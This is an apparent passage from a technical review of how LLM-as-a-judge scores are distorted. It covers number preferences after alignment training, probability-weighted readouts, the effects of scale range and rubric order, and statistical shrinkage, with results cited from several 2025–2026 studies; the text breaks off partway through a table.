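A *Tobit* model treats a score at either end of the scale as *censored*, meaning the true value is at least that extreme, and estimates effects on the latent scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how personalised AI stories change people's views on policy, used one to test whether a ceiling had hidden shifts in attitude and found no sign that it had. The Tobit still assumes equal steps between the two ends. Yamauchi (2019), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, develops a method that doesn't require this assumption. Hole and Ratcliffe (2025), in *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data*, offer an estimator of how the probability of each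 response changes.

Recomputing the result on several scales is easier. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) did this for accuracy, which rose from 17% to 62% on an easy benchmark tier and from 57% to 66% on real duplicates. The benchmark gain was larger in percentage points, in log-odds and as a share of errors removed. About 80% of that gain failed to carry over to real data on the first two scales, and 60% on the third. An extreme order-preserving relabelling could in principle make the gain on real duplicates the larger one, by stretching the interval from 62% to 66%, which only that gain covers. No such relabelling can reverse the sign of the difference if one group rises while the other falls, or if one group's rise covers the whole of the other's, as a rise from 2 to 5 covers one from 3 to 4.

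*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how judges' scores change when they see an earlier score, and tested whether a ceiling effect explained the falls it observed. The falls tended to be larger for scores that began close to the maximum of 5. But regression to the mean alone would create some of that pattern, because the starting score is used to calculate both the fall and the distance to the ceiling. A score that is high by chance starts near the maximum and then drops. Away from the ceiling, scores still fell by 0.23 points on average (95% interval 0.10 to 0.34), so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

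## Why language models overuse certain numbers

In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 gave the same score to many answers that it could tell apart. Some of that loss of detail happens at the last step of grading, when the judge turns its assessment into a printed number.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a number. Before writing each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw value, called a logit (Rasch analysts use the same word for a unit of log-odds). A standard formula turns these values into probabilities:

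P(y) = exp(l(y)/T) / Σ exp(l(k)/T)

Here l(y) is the logit of token y, the sum runs over all tokens k, and T is the *temperature*, which the user sets. At the position where the model writes the score, most of the probability usually falls on the numbers that the prompt allows. The software then either picks the most likely number, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. At a low temperature, a random draw almost always gives the most likely number, and raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

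Suppose a judge model spreads its probability over the scores 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a bias unrelated to the answer adds about 1.1 to the logit for 8. This triples the probability of 8 relative to the other scores.

| Answer | Chances of 6, 7, 8, 9 without the habit | Likeliest | Mean | Chances with the habit | Likeliest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40%, 35%, 20%, 5% | 6 | 6.90 | 29%, 25%, 43%, 4% | 8 | 7.21 |
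| Middling | 20%, 40%, 30%, 10% | 7 | 7.30 | 13%, 25%, 56%, 6% | 8 | 7.56 |
| Strong | 5%, 20%, 35%, 40% | 9 | 8.10 | 3%, 12%, 62%, 24% | 8 | 8.06 |

Greedy decoding now prints an 8 for all three answers. The probabilities still differ, and the mean scores calculated from them still rank the answers correctly, but the range of those means is about 0.8 points, down from 1.2. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would give the middling answer an 8 in 56% of cases. A temperature of 0.5 raises that to 79%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 40%.

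### Before and after alignment training

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, traced the overuse of certain numbers to *alignment training*, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They compared four small open models, Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, with the versions of each from before that stage. The models used a scale from 0 to 9 to score translations in seven language pairs, corrections of English and Japanese grammar, and the difficulty of words in nine languages. Each final score was the average of ten scores sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

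Before alignment training, the scores were spread out and varied from model to model. Afterwards, the translation and grammar scores clustered around 8. Human scores had a different distribution for each language pair, but the aligned models' distributions looked much alike. The table gives the results for English–German translation, where the effect was strongest. It reports excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal curve. The human scores had an excess kurtosis of 1.48.

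| Model | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Correlation with humans before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

A judge would reach a kurtosis of about 128 by giving about 99.2% of translations the same score and the rest one other score. It would reach 21 if the first share were 96%. The gap between Gemma and Llama in the table therefore exaggerates the difference in how concentrated their scores are. (The paper lists Qwen's kurtosis as 21.05, the same as Llama's, in one table, but as 4.21 in two others.)

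Across the three tasks, kurtosis rose after alignment training in 57 of the 76 comparisons in the published tables. For translation alone, it rose in 15 of 28: all seven language pairs for Gemma, five for Mistral, two for Llama and one for Qwen. Scores for translations from Nepali and Sinhala into English did not pile up heavily on one value, perhaps because the alignment data contain little of either language. However, scores can bunch on two neighbouring values even when kurtosis is low.

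Alignment training also made most of the models better graders. Their correlation with human scores rose in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons and fell in the other four, all of which involved Gemma. Llama's correlation on Romanian–English rose from 0.57 to 0.77. In the grammar task, 8 of 12 comparisons improved. Learning to follow the grading instructions usually improves grading more than overusing certain numbers harms it.

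Sato and colleagues found that higher kurtosis correlated with lower agreement with humans (−0.60 in both the translation and grammar tasks) and concluded that the pile-up is harmful. Poor judgment could also cause the pile-up, if a model falls back on a stock score when it can't judge the text. The paper concedes that unaligned models follow instructions poorly, so some of the variety in their scores may be random, which weakens the comparison with aligned models. Because the developers have not disclosed all of their alignment data and methods, outsiders can't tell which part of the training is responsible.

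### Attempts to spread the scores

Raising the temperature lowered the kurtosis of the scores, especially for the models that had concentrated their scores most heavily on a few numbers. But agreement with humans was highest at a temperature of 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three models, and it fell at higher settings. Random scores would also produce a flat distribution, so lower kurtosis does not show that grading has improved.

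*Distribution calibration* compares how often the judge gives each score, p(y), with how often humans give it, q(y), and weights each of the ten draws by q(y)/p(y). If humans give an 8 to 20% of translations and the judge to 60%, an 8 counts for a third as much as a score that both use equally often. On English–German translation, this cut Mistral's kurtosis from 52.9 to 3.4, but its correlation with humans fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Llama's correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.38 on the same task but fell from 0.18 to 0.02 on English grammar. The method can't correct a score when all ten draws are 8s, because their weighted average is 8 whatever the weights.

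Of the changes Sato and colleagues tried, changing the printed range worked best. Gemma's English–German correlation rose from 0.08 on the 0–9 scale to 0.14 on 1–100. Mistral's correlation on English grammar rose from 0.25 on 0–9 to 0.33 on 1–5. But Qwen did best on 0–9 in both tests, and finding the best range for a given model requires human-rated examples.

### Favourite numbers outside grading

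A grader may give many 8s because it favors the number itself or because it judges that most of the work deserves an 8. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) separated these explanations by asking models for random numbers, which involves no work to judge. A fair generator would produce every number equally often, so any departure from that is a preference for certain numbers themselves.

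They turned the preference into a correction for each number:

B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

U(y) is the equal share that y should get, and P_random(y) is the probability that the model gives it, averaged over ten wordings of the request. During grading, the program adds λB(y) to the logit of y, with the strength λ tuned on human-rated examples. If asked for a random number from 6 to 9, the judge in the first table would pick 8 half the time instead of a quarter of the time. With λ = 1, the correction cuts the weight of 8 to a third relative to the other numbers. This restores the original probabilities exactly, but only if the habit is equally strong when the model grades and when it picks random numbers. Asato and colleagues therefore also tested a version that puts the grading instructions before the request.

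The five models, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters, were biased towards different numbers. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus, a model trained for grading, were biased towards the highest numbers available, Gemma 2 9B towards both ends of the scale, and Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B mostly towards 1. The version with grading instructions raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for the coherence of summaries, from 0.62 to 0.72 for the similarity of two sentences, and from 0.56 to 0.62 for how closely two sentences are related in meaning. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models improved by about 0.02 on average, and Mistral hardly changed.

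The correction failed on a fourth task, scoring the helpfulness of chatbot answers from 0 to 4. The average rank correlation rose only from 0.130 to 0.138, and the ordinary correlation fell slightly. Four of the five models gave most answers a 3, while the most common human score was 4. But the models seldom picked 3 as a random number, so the correction treated it as underused and raised its probability further. A general bias toward the number 3 therefore can't explain why the models gave that score so often. The rubric may have contributed, since it defined a 3 as an answer that succeeds but "could be slightly more comprehensive", which is true of almost any decent answer.

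*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to think that a default score partly reflects how a judge evaluates answers. When judges were told to be strict, their average score on a 1–10 scale dropped from about 8.5 to about 5.5, which would not happen if they simply had a fixed preference for one digit. The paper mainly studies irrelevant cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer. Unfavourable cues lowered the scores of all seven judges, while favourable ones raised them little or not at all, as if each judge started from a default score and mostly deducted from it. In three open models, the paper also identifies directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to such cues. Adding one of these directions while the model graded a clean answer lowered the score, and a random change of the same size had less than a tenth of the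 effect. Because these directions correspond to cues rather than digits, they don't explain where the default comes from.

Newer models still overuse certain numbers. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded answers on an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, and 58.5% of its scores were exactly 7.0. Nothing about the answers makes a point 80% of the way up the scale special, so the model must have chosen 7.0 so often because it is a round number.

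### Turning the scale upside down

If a judge follows the rubric, it shouldn't matter whether 5 or 1 stands for "excellent". In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, on five benchmarks. They reversed the numbers in each rubric but kept the descriptions, then converted each reversed score back by subtracting it from the sum of the scale's lowest and highest scores. On a 1–5 scale, for example, a reversed score of 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4.

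Judges also contradict themselves when nothing changes. Even at a temperature of 0, two runs with the same rubric gave the same score in only 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge and benchmark. Kim and colleagues therefore subtracted this background disagreement:

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark and zero in the other. It was above 0.02, the size that the researchers treat as meaningful, in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the 95% interval was also entirely above zero. Agreement between normal and reversed runs would be misleading without subtracting it from the agreement between simple repeats. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, normal and reversed runs agreed 81% of the time for Gemma 4 31B and 82% for GPT-5.4. But Gemma repeated its own scores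 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%, so their deficits were 0.17 and 0.04. GPT-4o-mini's deficit was 0.25, meaning that reversal changed about 25 more scores in every 100 than a simple repeat would. Larger models did not always have smaller deficits. A Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters had larger deficits than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

These results show that the numbers influence the judgment, but not that judges favor particular digits. Models have presumably seen far more rubrics in which high numbers are good, and a judge might revert to that convention. The test also can't detect a preference for the middle number of a scale. A judge that gave every answer a 3 out of 5 would have a deficit of zero, because 6 − 3 = 3.

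Averaging the normal and reversed scores makes the result less dependent on either direction. It brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though the interval included zero in four of those 13. On benchmarks with pairs of answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 comparisons. Some of that gain would probably come from averaging any two runs, even in the same direction, because averaging reduces noise and breaks ties.

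### Reading the probabilities directly

The means in the first table ranked the three answers correctly even when the judge printed an 8 for each. A program with access to the probabilities can use them as the score:

score = Σ y × P(y)

G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading summaries and dialogue, scored texts in this way. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT rated research on a scale of one to four stars. In one run it gave 90% of the probability to a 3 and 10% to a 4, so the weighted score was 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1. In four repeats it printed a 3 each time, but the weighted score varied between 3.08 and 3.18, so the extra decimals are partly noise.

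A judge's probabilities for each possible score contain useful information that its likeliest score leaves out. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the probability-weighted mean with the likeliest score for four judges on pairs of answers that people had ranked. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges graded answers one at a time from 1 to 9 on the benchmark RewardBench, using the mean raised accuracy from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the benefit came from ties. The likeliest scores tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and in those pairs the mean picked the right answer about 70% of the time.

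Written reasoning makes the mean of a judge's score probabilities less useful. Once a judge has written that an answer is thorough but misses a key point, most of the probability falls on one score. Having GPT-4o reason before scoring cut the standard deviation of its score probabilities from about 0.8 points to 0.3, and the mean's advantage over the likeliest score shrank from 4.0 to 2.3 percentage points. When GPT-4o and Llama graded single answers on RewardBench, the mean without reasoning was more accurate than the mean with reasoning or the likeliest score with or without it. Wang and colleagues tested only brief explanations, so their result may not apply to models trained to reason at length before they answer.

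*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, the source of the top-heavy scores described earlier, compared three such readouts. The first was the weighted mean. The second was the probability that the model would say "yes" when asked whether the answer was good. The third was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a score from the model's internal activity just before it writes. The printed scores from the study's twelve judges left ample room for improvement. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 69%. The table shows the average accuracy on ten sets of paired answers, with ties in the printed scores broken at random.

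| Judge | Printed score, 1–10 | Weighted mean | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

The gain was larger when the judges ranked answers from 22 models to the same prompt, as in best-of-n. With the weighted mean, Llama's rank correlation with a reference ranking by GPT-5-mini rose from 0.30 to 0.45. The prompt also changed, so not all of this gain is due to the readout. The judge wrote feedback before giving a printed score, but gave only a number for the weighted mean.

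For absolute scores, using the weighted mean barely changed the correlation with reference ratings. The average correlation was 0.60 for Llama and 0.64 for Selene, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for the printed scores. Anyone can shift and stretch real-valued scores, and the paper argues that this solves the calibration problem. But the probabilities don't show how far to shift them. In the first table, the weighted mean for the weak answer is 0.3 points too high, and a program that has only the judge's output can't detect the error.

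### When a readout cannot help

Many readouts use only the probabilities of the permitted numbers, rescaled to add up to 1, so they return a score even when the model is about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the allowed replies. Qwen3 4B began by answering the quoted question in 98% of cases, and the five numbers typically had a combined probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵. The rescaled forecasts of three Qwen3 models predicted whether a reader would succeed no better than chance.

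Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" moved most of the probability onto the permitted numbers and made the forecasts somewhat informative, though still slightly less accurate than always saying 50%. Graders often get this kind of prompt because the work they grade comes with its own instructions. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 judge configurations in OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, include a lettered question in the prompt and then take the first A or B in the judge's reply as its answer.

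A readout also fails if the permitted numbers start with the same token. G-Eval's prompt ends in a colon with no space after it. Adding a space in front of each number raised their combined probability on Qwen3 4B from almost zero to 99%. But all five numbers then began with the same space token, so every summary got the same score on all seven models tested. The same problem may explain the poor weighted means of Qwen3 14B in the table above, though the study attributes them to poorly calibrated probabilities. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so on a scale of 0 to 10, a program that reads only the first token would count a 10 as a 1. Prometheus failed because it didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number.

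When the judge reasons before scoring, the program must also distinguish the score digit from other numbers in the text, such as the 2 in "Step 2". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that grade answers about images, did this by searching for the label "Score:". It also had to assign a tiny made-up probability to any score missing from the 20 most likely tokens.

Some commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. Averaging repeated draws approximates the weighted mean, but it takes many draws to get close. With the probabilities in the first table, averaging ten draws at a temperature of 1 would put the weak answer above the middling one about one time in seven. Averaging a hundred draws would almost always get the order right, at ten times the cost.

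## How the printed rating scale changes the scores

A prompt that asks for a score has to name a scale, and evaluators mostly choose one by habit. To compare results from different scales, they convert each score to its position between the two ends:

converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Converting scores to a scale of 0 to 100 turns both a 4 on a scale of 0 to 5 and an 8 on a scale of 0 to 10 into 80. The conversion assumes that the scale in the prompt changes only the number a judge reports, not its assessment of the answer. Researchers can test this assumption by changing only the scale.

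### Thirteen scales for the same answers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the test with thirteen scales in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and graded its own answers on every scale. The grading prompt contained no rubric, only a request for one number between the scale's minimum and maximum. The table shows eight of the scales on three benchmarks, MATH-500 (mathematics), Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) and IFEval (instructions with explicit constraints). "Moved" is the share of answers whose converted score differs by more than 10 points from the 0–5 result.

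| Scale | Mean, MATH-500 | Mean, Arena-Hard | Moved, MATH-500 | Moved, Arena-Hard | Moved, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 86.5 | 97.4 | – | – | – |
| 0 to 10 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 4.8% | 6.2% | 20.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 5.0% | 6.6% | 24.2% |
| 3 to 15 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 8.4% | 9.4% | 27.7% |
| −5 to 5 | 87.2 | 97.6 | 5.2% | 5.0% | 21.4% |
| −5 to 2 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 8.6% | 7.2% | 25.7% |
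| 0.3 to 0.7 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 9.0% | 23.4% | 32.2% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 8.8% | 28.8% | 36.4% |

Across all twelve alternatives to the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. A judge that gives only whole numbers on 0–5 moves in steps of 20 points, so rounding there can shift a score by at most 10 and can't produce these changes by itself. Ordinary inconsistency between runs can, and these figures include it, whereas *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* subtracted the disagreement between two identical runs. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was lowest for the 0–10 scale, at 9.6%, and was 24.0% for 0.74–1.48. Even if every change on 0–10 were noise, the 0.74–1.48 scale would have moved about another 14% of the scores.

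With two more benchmarks of open-ended work included, an average of 19.9% of scores moved on the four tasks that call for judgment, compared with 11.8% on the four with checkable answers. A right or wrong answer belongs at one end of any scale, while a decent essay could fit at many points. But only 9.9% of scores moved on Arena-Hard, a judgment task, fewer than on the mathematics contest AIME (14.6%). Arena-Hard's scores were already close to the top on the 0–5 scale, and full marks convert to 100 on every scale.

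The study compared seventeen judges on only two of the scales, 0–5 and 0.74–1.48, using science and mathematics questions. The share of scores that moved ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 99.1% for a Llama 3.1 model. It was 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 94.0% for another Llama 3.1 model. Stronger judges usually moved a smaller share, but the smallest Qwen3 model moved the least in its family. Knowing which answer is better seems to be a separate skill from placing it on an unfamiliar scale. Gemma 3 4B moved 88% of its scores, yet it could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well. It scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

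The effect of the scale also depends on the language of the instructions. When GPT-5-mini graded English answers to coding problems on a 0.74–1.48 scale, the share of scores that moved rose from 19% with English instructions to 47% with Korean ones.

### Why the maximum is so common

The same study varied the end points separately, this time using 0–100 as the standard.

| Range | Most common score | Its share | Converts to | Moved by more than 10 |
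|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3 to 4 | 4.0 | 77.0% | 100 | 15.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |
| 0.74 to 15.74 | 15.74 | 42.0% | 100 | 9.6% |

A prompt with no rubric contains only two scores, the minimum and the maximum, and only the maximum is an obvious score for good work. GPT-5-mini considered most of its answers good, so it could copy the maximum from the prompt, even when that was 15.74. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, the judge often wrote 7.0, the score it also preferred on the 6–7 scale. That is full marks on 6–7 but converts to only 80 out of 100 on 6.2–7.2. On the 1.3–2.04 scale, a second cluster of scores appeared at 2.00, but this had little effect because 2.00 converts to 95.

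This account fits most of the table, but the study doesn't settle the cause, and a preference for round numbers can't explain why the judge gave 4.6 more often than 4.7. The 59.2% for that range probably also overstates the problem, because a 4.6 converts to exactly 90, which is on the threshold when the standard gives 100. Only 22.7% of scores moved by more than 20 points.

Small scoring errors matter more on narrow ranges. When scores are converted to a 100-point scale, an error of a tenth of a point becomes 25 points on a 0.3–0.7 range, 10 on any range one point wide, and less than 1 on 0.74–15.74.

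Two changes to the prompt brought scores closer to those given on the 0–5 scale. One listed every permitted score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. On MATH-500 with the 6.2–7.2 range, the share of scores more than 10 points from the 0–5 result fell from 64.8% to 25.4% with the list and to 3.2% with the explanation. On Arena-Hard, it fell from 97.1% to only 93.7% with the list and 71.6% with the explanation, perhaps because "fully correct" means little for an open-ended request. The explanation reduced the share in all 18 combinations of benchmark and range, and the list did so in 17. These reductions show greater consistency with the 0–5 result, not necessarily greater accuracy, and on that scale GPT-5-mini gave its own answers full marks 78.9% of the time.

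### Shifted numbers and minus signs

*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) compared five-point scales that differed only in their starting number. The LLM judges rated the coherence of news summaries, and the table gives the rank correlation between their scores and human ratings.

| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
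| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Both Qwen models did best on the familiar 1–5, but Llama did best on 3–7, so familiarity isn't the whole story. On 2–6, Llama heaped its scores on 4. Qwen2.5 7B favoured the digit 2 both on 0–4, where it is the middle score, and on 2–6, where it is the worst. (Some of those 2s may be failures, because the program recorded an unreadable reply as the lowest score.)

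Models from one family favour similar digits, so Fujinuma reduced the problem by subtracting a multiple of a smaller model's log-probabilities from the judge's. This raised the average correlation across the four ranges from 0.39 to 0.44 for Qwen2.5 14B and from 0.34 to 0.38 for Llama. It slightly lowered Llama's correlation on 0–4 and 3–7, where the judge had been doing well.

Negative numbers cause a different error because they change what zero seems to mean. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested how five recent models scored news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. The 16 scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, used whole numbers or decimals, and either included negative values or left them out. Changing one of these features moved scores by an average of 8.5 to 9.8 converted points and put 18% to 20%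 of the texts in a different third of the scale.

Toxicity ratings were by far the most sensitive to the scale, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category, compared with 8% to 10% of film reviews. Zero is a natural neutral point for sentiment, which runs from negative to positive, but toxicity runs from none to a lot. A judge that gives a harmless comment a 0 on a scale of −5 to 5 places it halfway up, and a mildly rude comment at +2 lands in the top third. The prompt reserved the lowest score for comments with no toxicity, but on scales with decimals the models still put 47% to 52% of comments in the top third when the scale had negative values, compared with 12% to 22% when it didn't. Jo and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which people made a similar mistake, choosing the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10.

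Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found the same effect with ten models and compared the scores with human ratings. They converted all ratings to a 1–7 scale. Judges using −3 to 3, which has the same seven points, rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, but the scale barely affected sentiment ratings. In the worst case, changing the scale alone shifted a toxicity judge's average by 0.93 points.

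The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether a better prompt helps. Detailed rubrics made almost no difference in Jo and colleagues' experiments. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts cut the average toxicity bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points, with most of the reduction on the −3 to 3 scale. The content of the prompts could explain the difference. Jo and colleagues' rubrics mainly list what to look for, such as insults and threats. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's long prompts describe each score and include example sentences with their correct scores, which shows the judge where a harmless sentence belongs.

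### How many points to offer

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends a 0–5 scale. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. The paper measures agreement between the average human and the average model with the *intraclass correlation*, which falls when two sets of scores differ in order, level or spread. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

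These numbers don't show that a six-point scale is better than an eleven-point one, because everyone was free to use fractions. They may not even show that the models did worse on 0–10, since some of that scale's apparent weakness may come from a handful of human raters. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 (0.950) than on the other scales. The humans agreed less, almost entirely because agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10. Agreement among the six women hardly changed.

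The ranking of the scales also varied by task and judge. Agreement was highest on 0–10 for MT-Bench's chat questions and on 0–100 for sentence similarity, but each benchmark had only 25 items, so these differences could be due to chance. Mistral 7B agreed best with humans on 0–100. For Llama 3.3 70B, 0–10 was the worst scale by intraclass correlation but the best by average error.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges were slightly more accurate on finer scales. The average error was 0.44 points on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales, compared with 0.55 on the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales. Much of that difference could come from rounding. Each human score was the average of 10 or 15 ratings, so it was rarely a whole number. If such averages are spread evenly between whole numbers, a perfect judge restricted to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would still miss by a quarter of a point on average.

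The supplementary results of Jo and colleagues are consistent with this. For film reviews, where the human score was an average of 20 ratings, three-point scales had the lowest correlations (0.87 to 0.90, compared with up to 0.95 for other scales). For political leaning, where the only labels were left, centre and right, agreement fell from 0.58 with three points to 0.48 with 21, on a measure that weights the three categories equally. Those labels are a poor standard because they described the news outlet rather than the sentence. Still, most of the conflict between these recommendations comes from how success is measured, since fine scales do well against averaged ratings and coarse scales do well against broad categories. The judge model also matters. Sato and colleagues found that Gemma improved with a 1–100 scale and Mistral with a 1–5 scale.

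### The order and labels of the rubric

When a rubric describes each score, AI judges can favour a score because of its position in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured this by showing six open models the same five-point rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS 20B favoured the first position, picking it 28% of the time, and GPT-OSS 120B had almost no preference. The bias persisted on rubrics with two, three and nine points.

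When the scale is printed in the usual order, from 1 to 5, a judge's bias toward the last position raises its scores, and a bias toward the first lowers them. Part of a judge's apparent leniency can therefore come from the prompt's layout. Changing the rubric's order also changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested rubrics that listed the scores from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and rubrics that replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. With the descending rubric, GPT-4o changed 20% to 24% of its scores and Qwen3 8B changed 32% to 46%. Letter grades changed 18% to 37% of scores, depending on the judge and dataset. These percentages, too, include any scores that would have changed if the judge had graded the same answers again with the original rubric.

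The paper advises evaluators to use unconventional scales, such as descending rubrics or letter grades, but its results only partly support this advice. On the two datasets with human ratings, the descending order raised the rank correlation in 8 of 10 comparisons, by 0.03 at most. Letter grades raised it in 5, and Roman numerals and random order in 3 each. On the other two datasets, which used GPT-4.1's scores as the standard, the descending order helped in only 3 of 10. Gemma and GPT-OSS 20B have opposite position preferences, so no single order is likely to suit every judge.

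Averaging over several orders is safer. With ten judgments per answer, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that varying the order gave a higher correlation with human ratings than repeating the usual order in 8 of 12 comparisons, and it was never detectably worse. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain and five gave about 85%.

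### Choosing a scale

An AI judge may not use the extra numbers on a longer scale. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 gave many tied scores on a 0–100 scale. The models tested by Jo and colleagues still tended to give whole numbers and midpoints when decimals were allowed. An evaluator who wants finer distinctions should count the distinct scores and ties on a sample of real answers before choosing a longer scale.

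For most work, a range such as 0–5 or 0–10 is a sensible start, with the lowest number meaning absence when the property has a natural zero. The prompt should define both ends of the scale and, if possible, include scored examples. Repeating the main comparison on a second scale is also worthwhile.

Rankings of whole systems may well stay the same when the scale changes. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, GPT-5-mini graded eight models on six scales, and their order never changed on either benchmark tested, though most of the models were far apart. Their scores did change, even after being converted to a common range. With a pass mark of 60 on Arena-Hard, five models pass on the 0–5 scale, four on 0.74–1.48 and six on −2.35 to 7.85. Applying the same correction to every model wouldn't fix this, because moving from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 lowered the best model's score by 7 points and the worst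 model's by 12. To link results from two scales, an evaluator needs a set of answers that the same judge has scored on both.

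## Why graders are generous and avoid the ends of the scale

The printed scale and the numbers a judge tends to pick affect how it reports a score, but they don't explain why judges so often accept work that is wrong. One explanation is that when a judge can't check an answer, it has to estimate the answer's quality, and a sensible estimate stays close to the usual quality of similar answers.

### The best guess is a cautious one

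Suppose an answer has quality q and the grader gets a noisy impression of it, e = q + noise, where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². Before reading the answer, the grader expects work of quality μ, and quality varies around that with variance τ². The score mixes the impression with the expectation:

score = μ + λ(e − μ)

The error in this score is (1 − λ)(μ − q) + λ × noise. If μ is right on average, the expected squared error is (1 − λ)²τ² + λ²σ², which is smallest when λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). So the best λ is below 1 whenever the impression contains noise, and it falls towards 0 as the noise grows. If τ² and σ² are both 1, the best λ is 0.5, and the mixture has half the expected squared error of the raw impression. A grader meant to score each answer as accurately as possible should therefore compress its scores.

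The noise cancels out over many answers of the same quality. The table gives the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, when the grader expects a 3.8.

| Weight on the evidence (λ) | Quality 1 | Quality 3 | Quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
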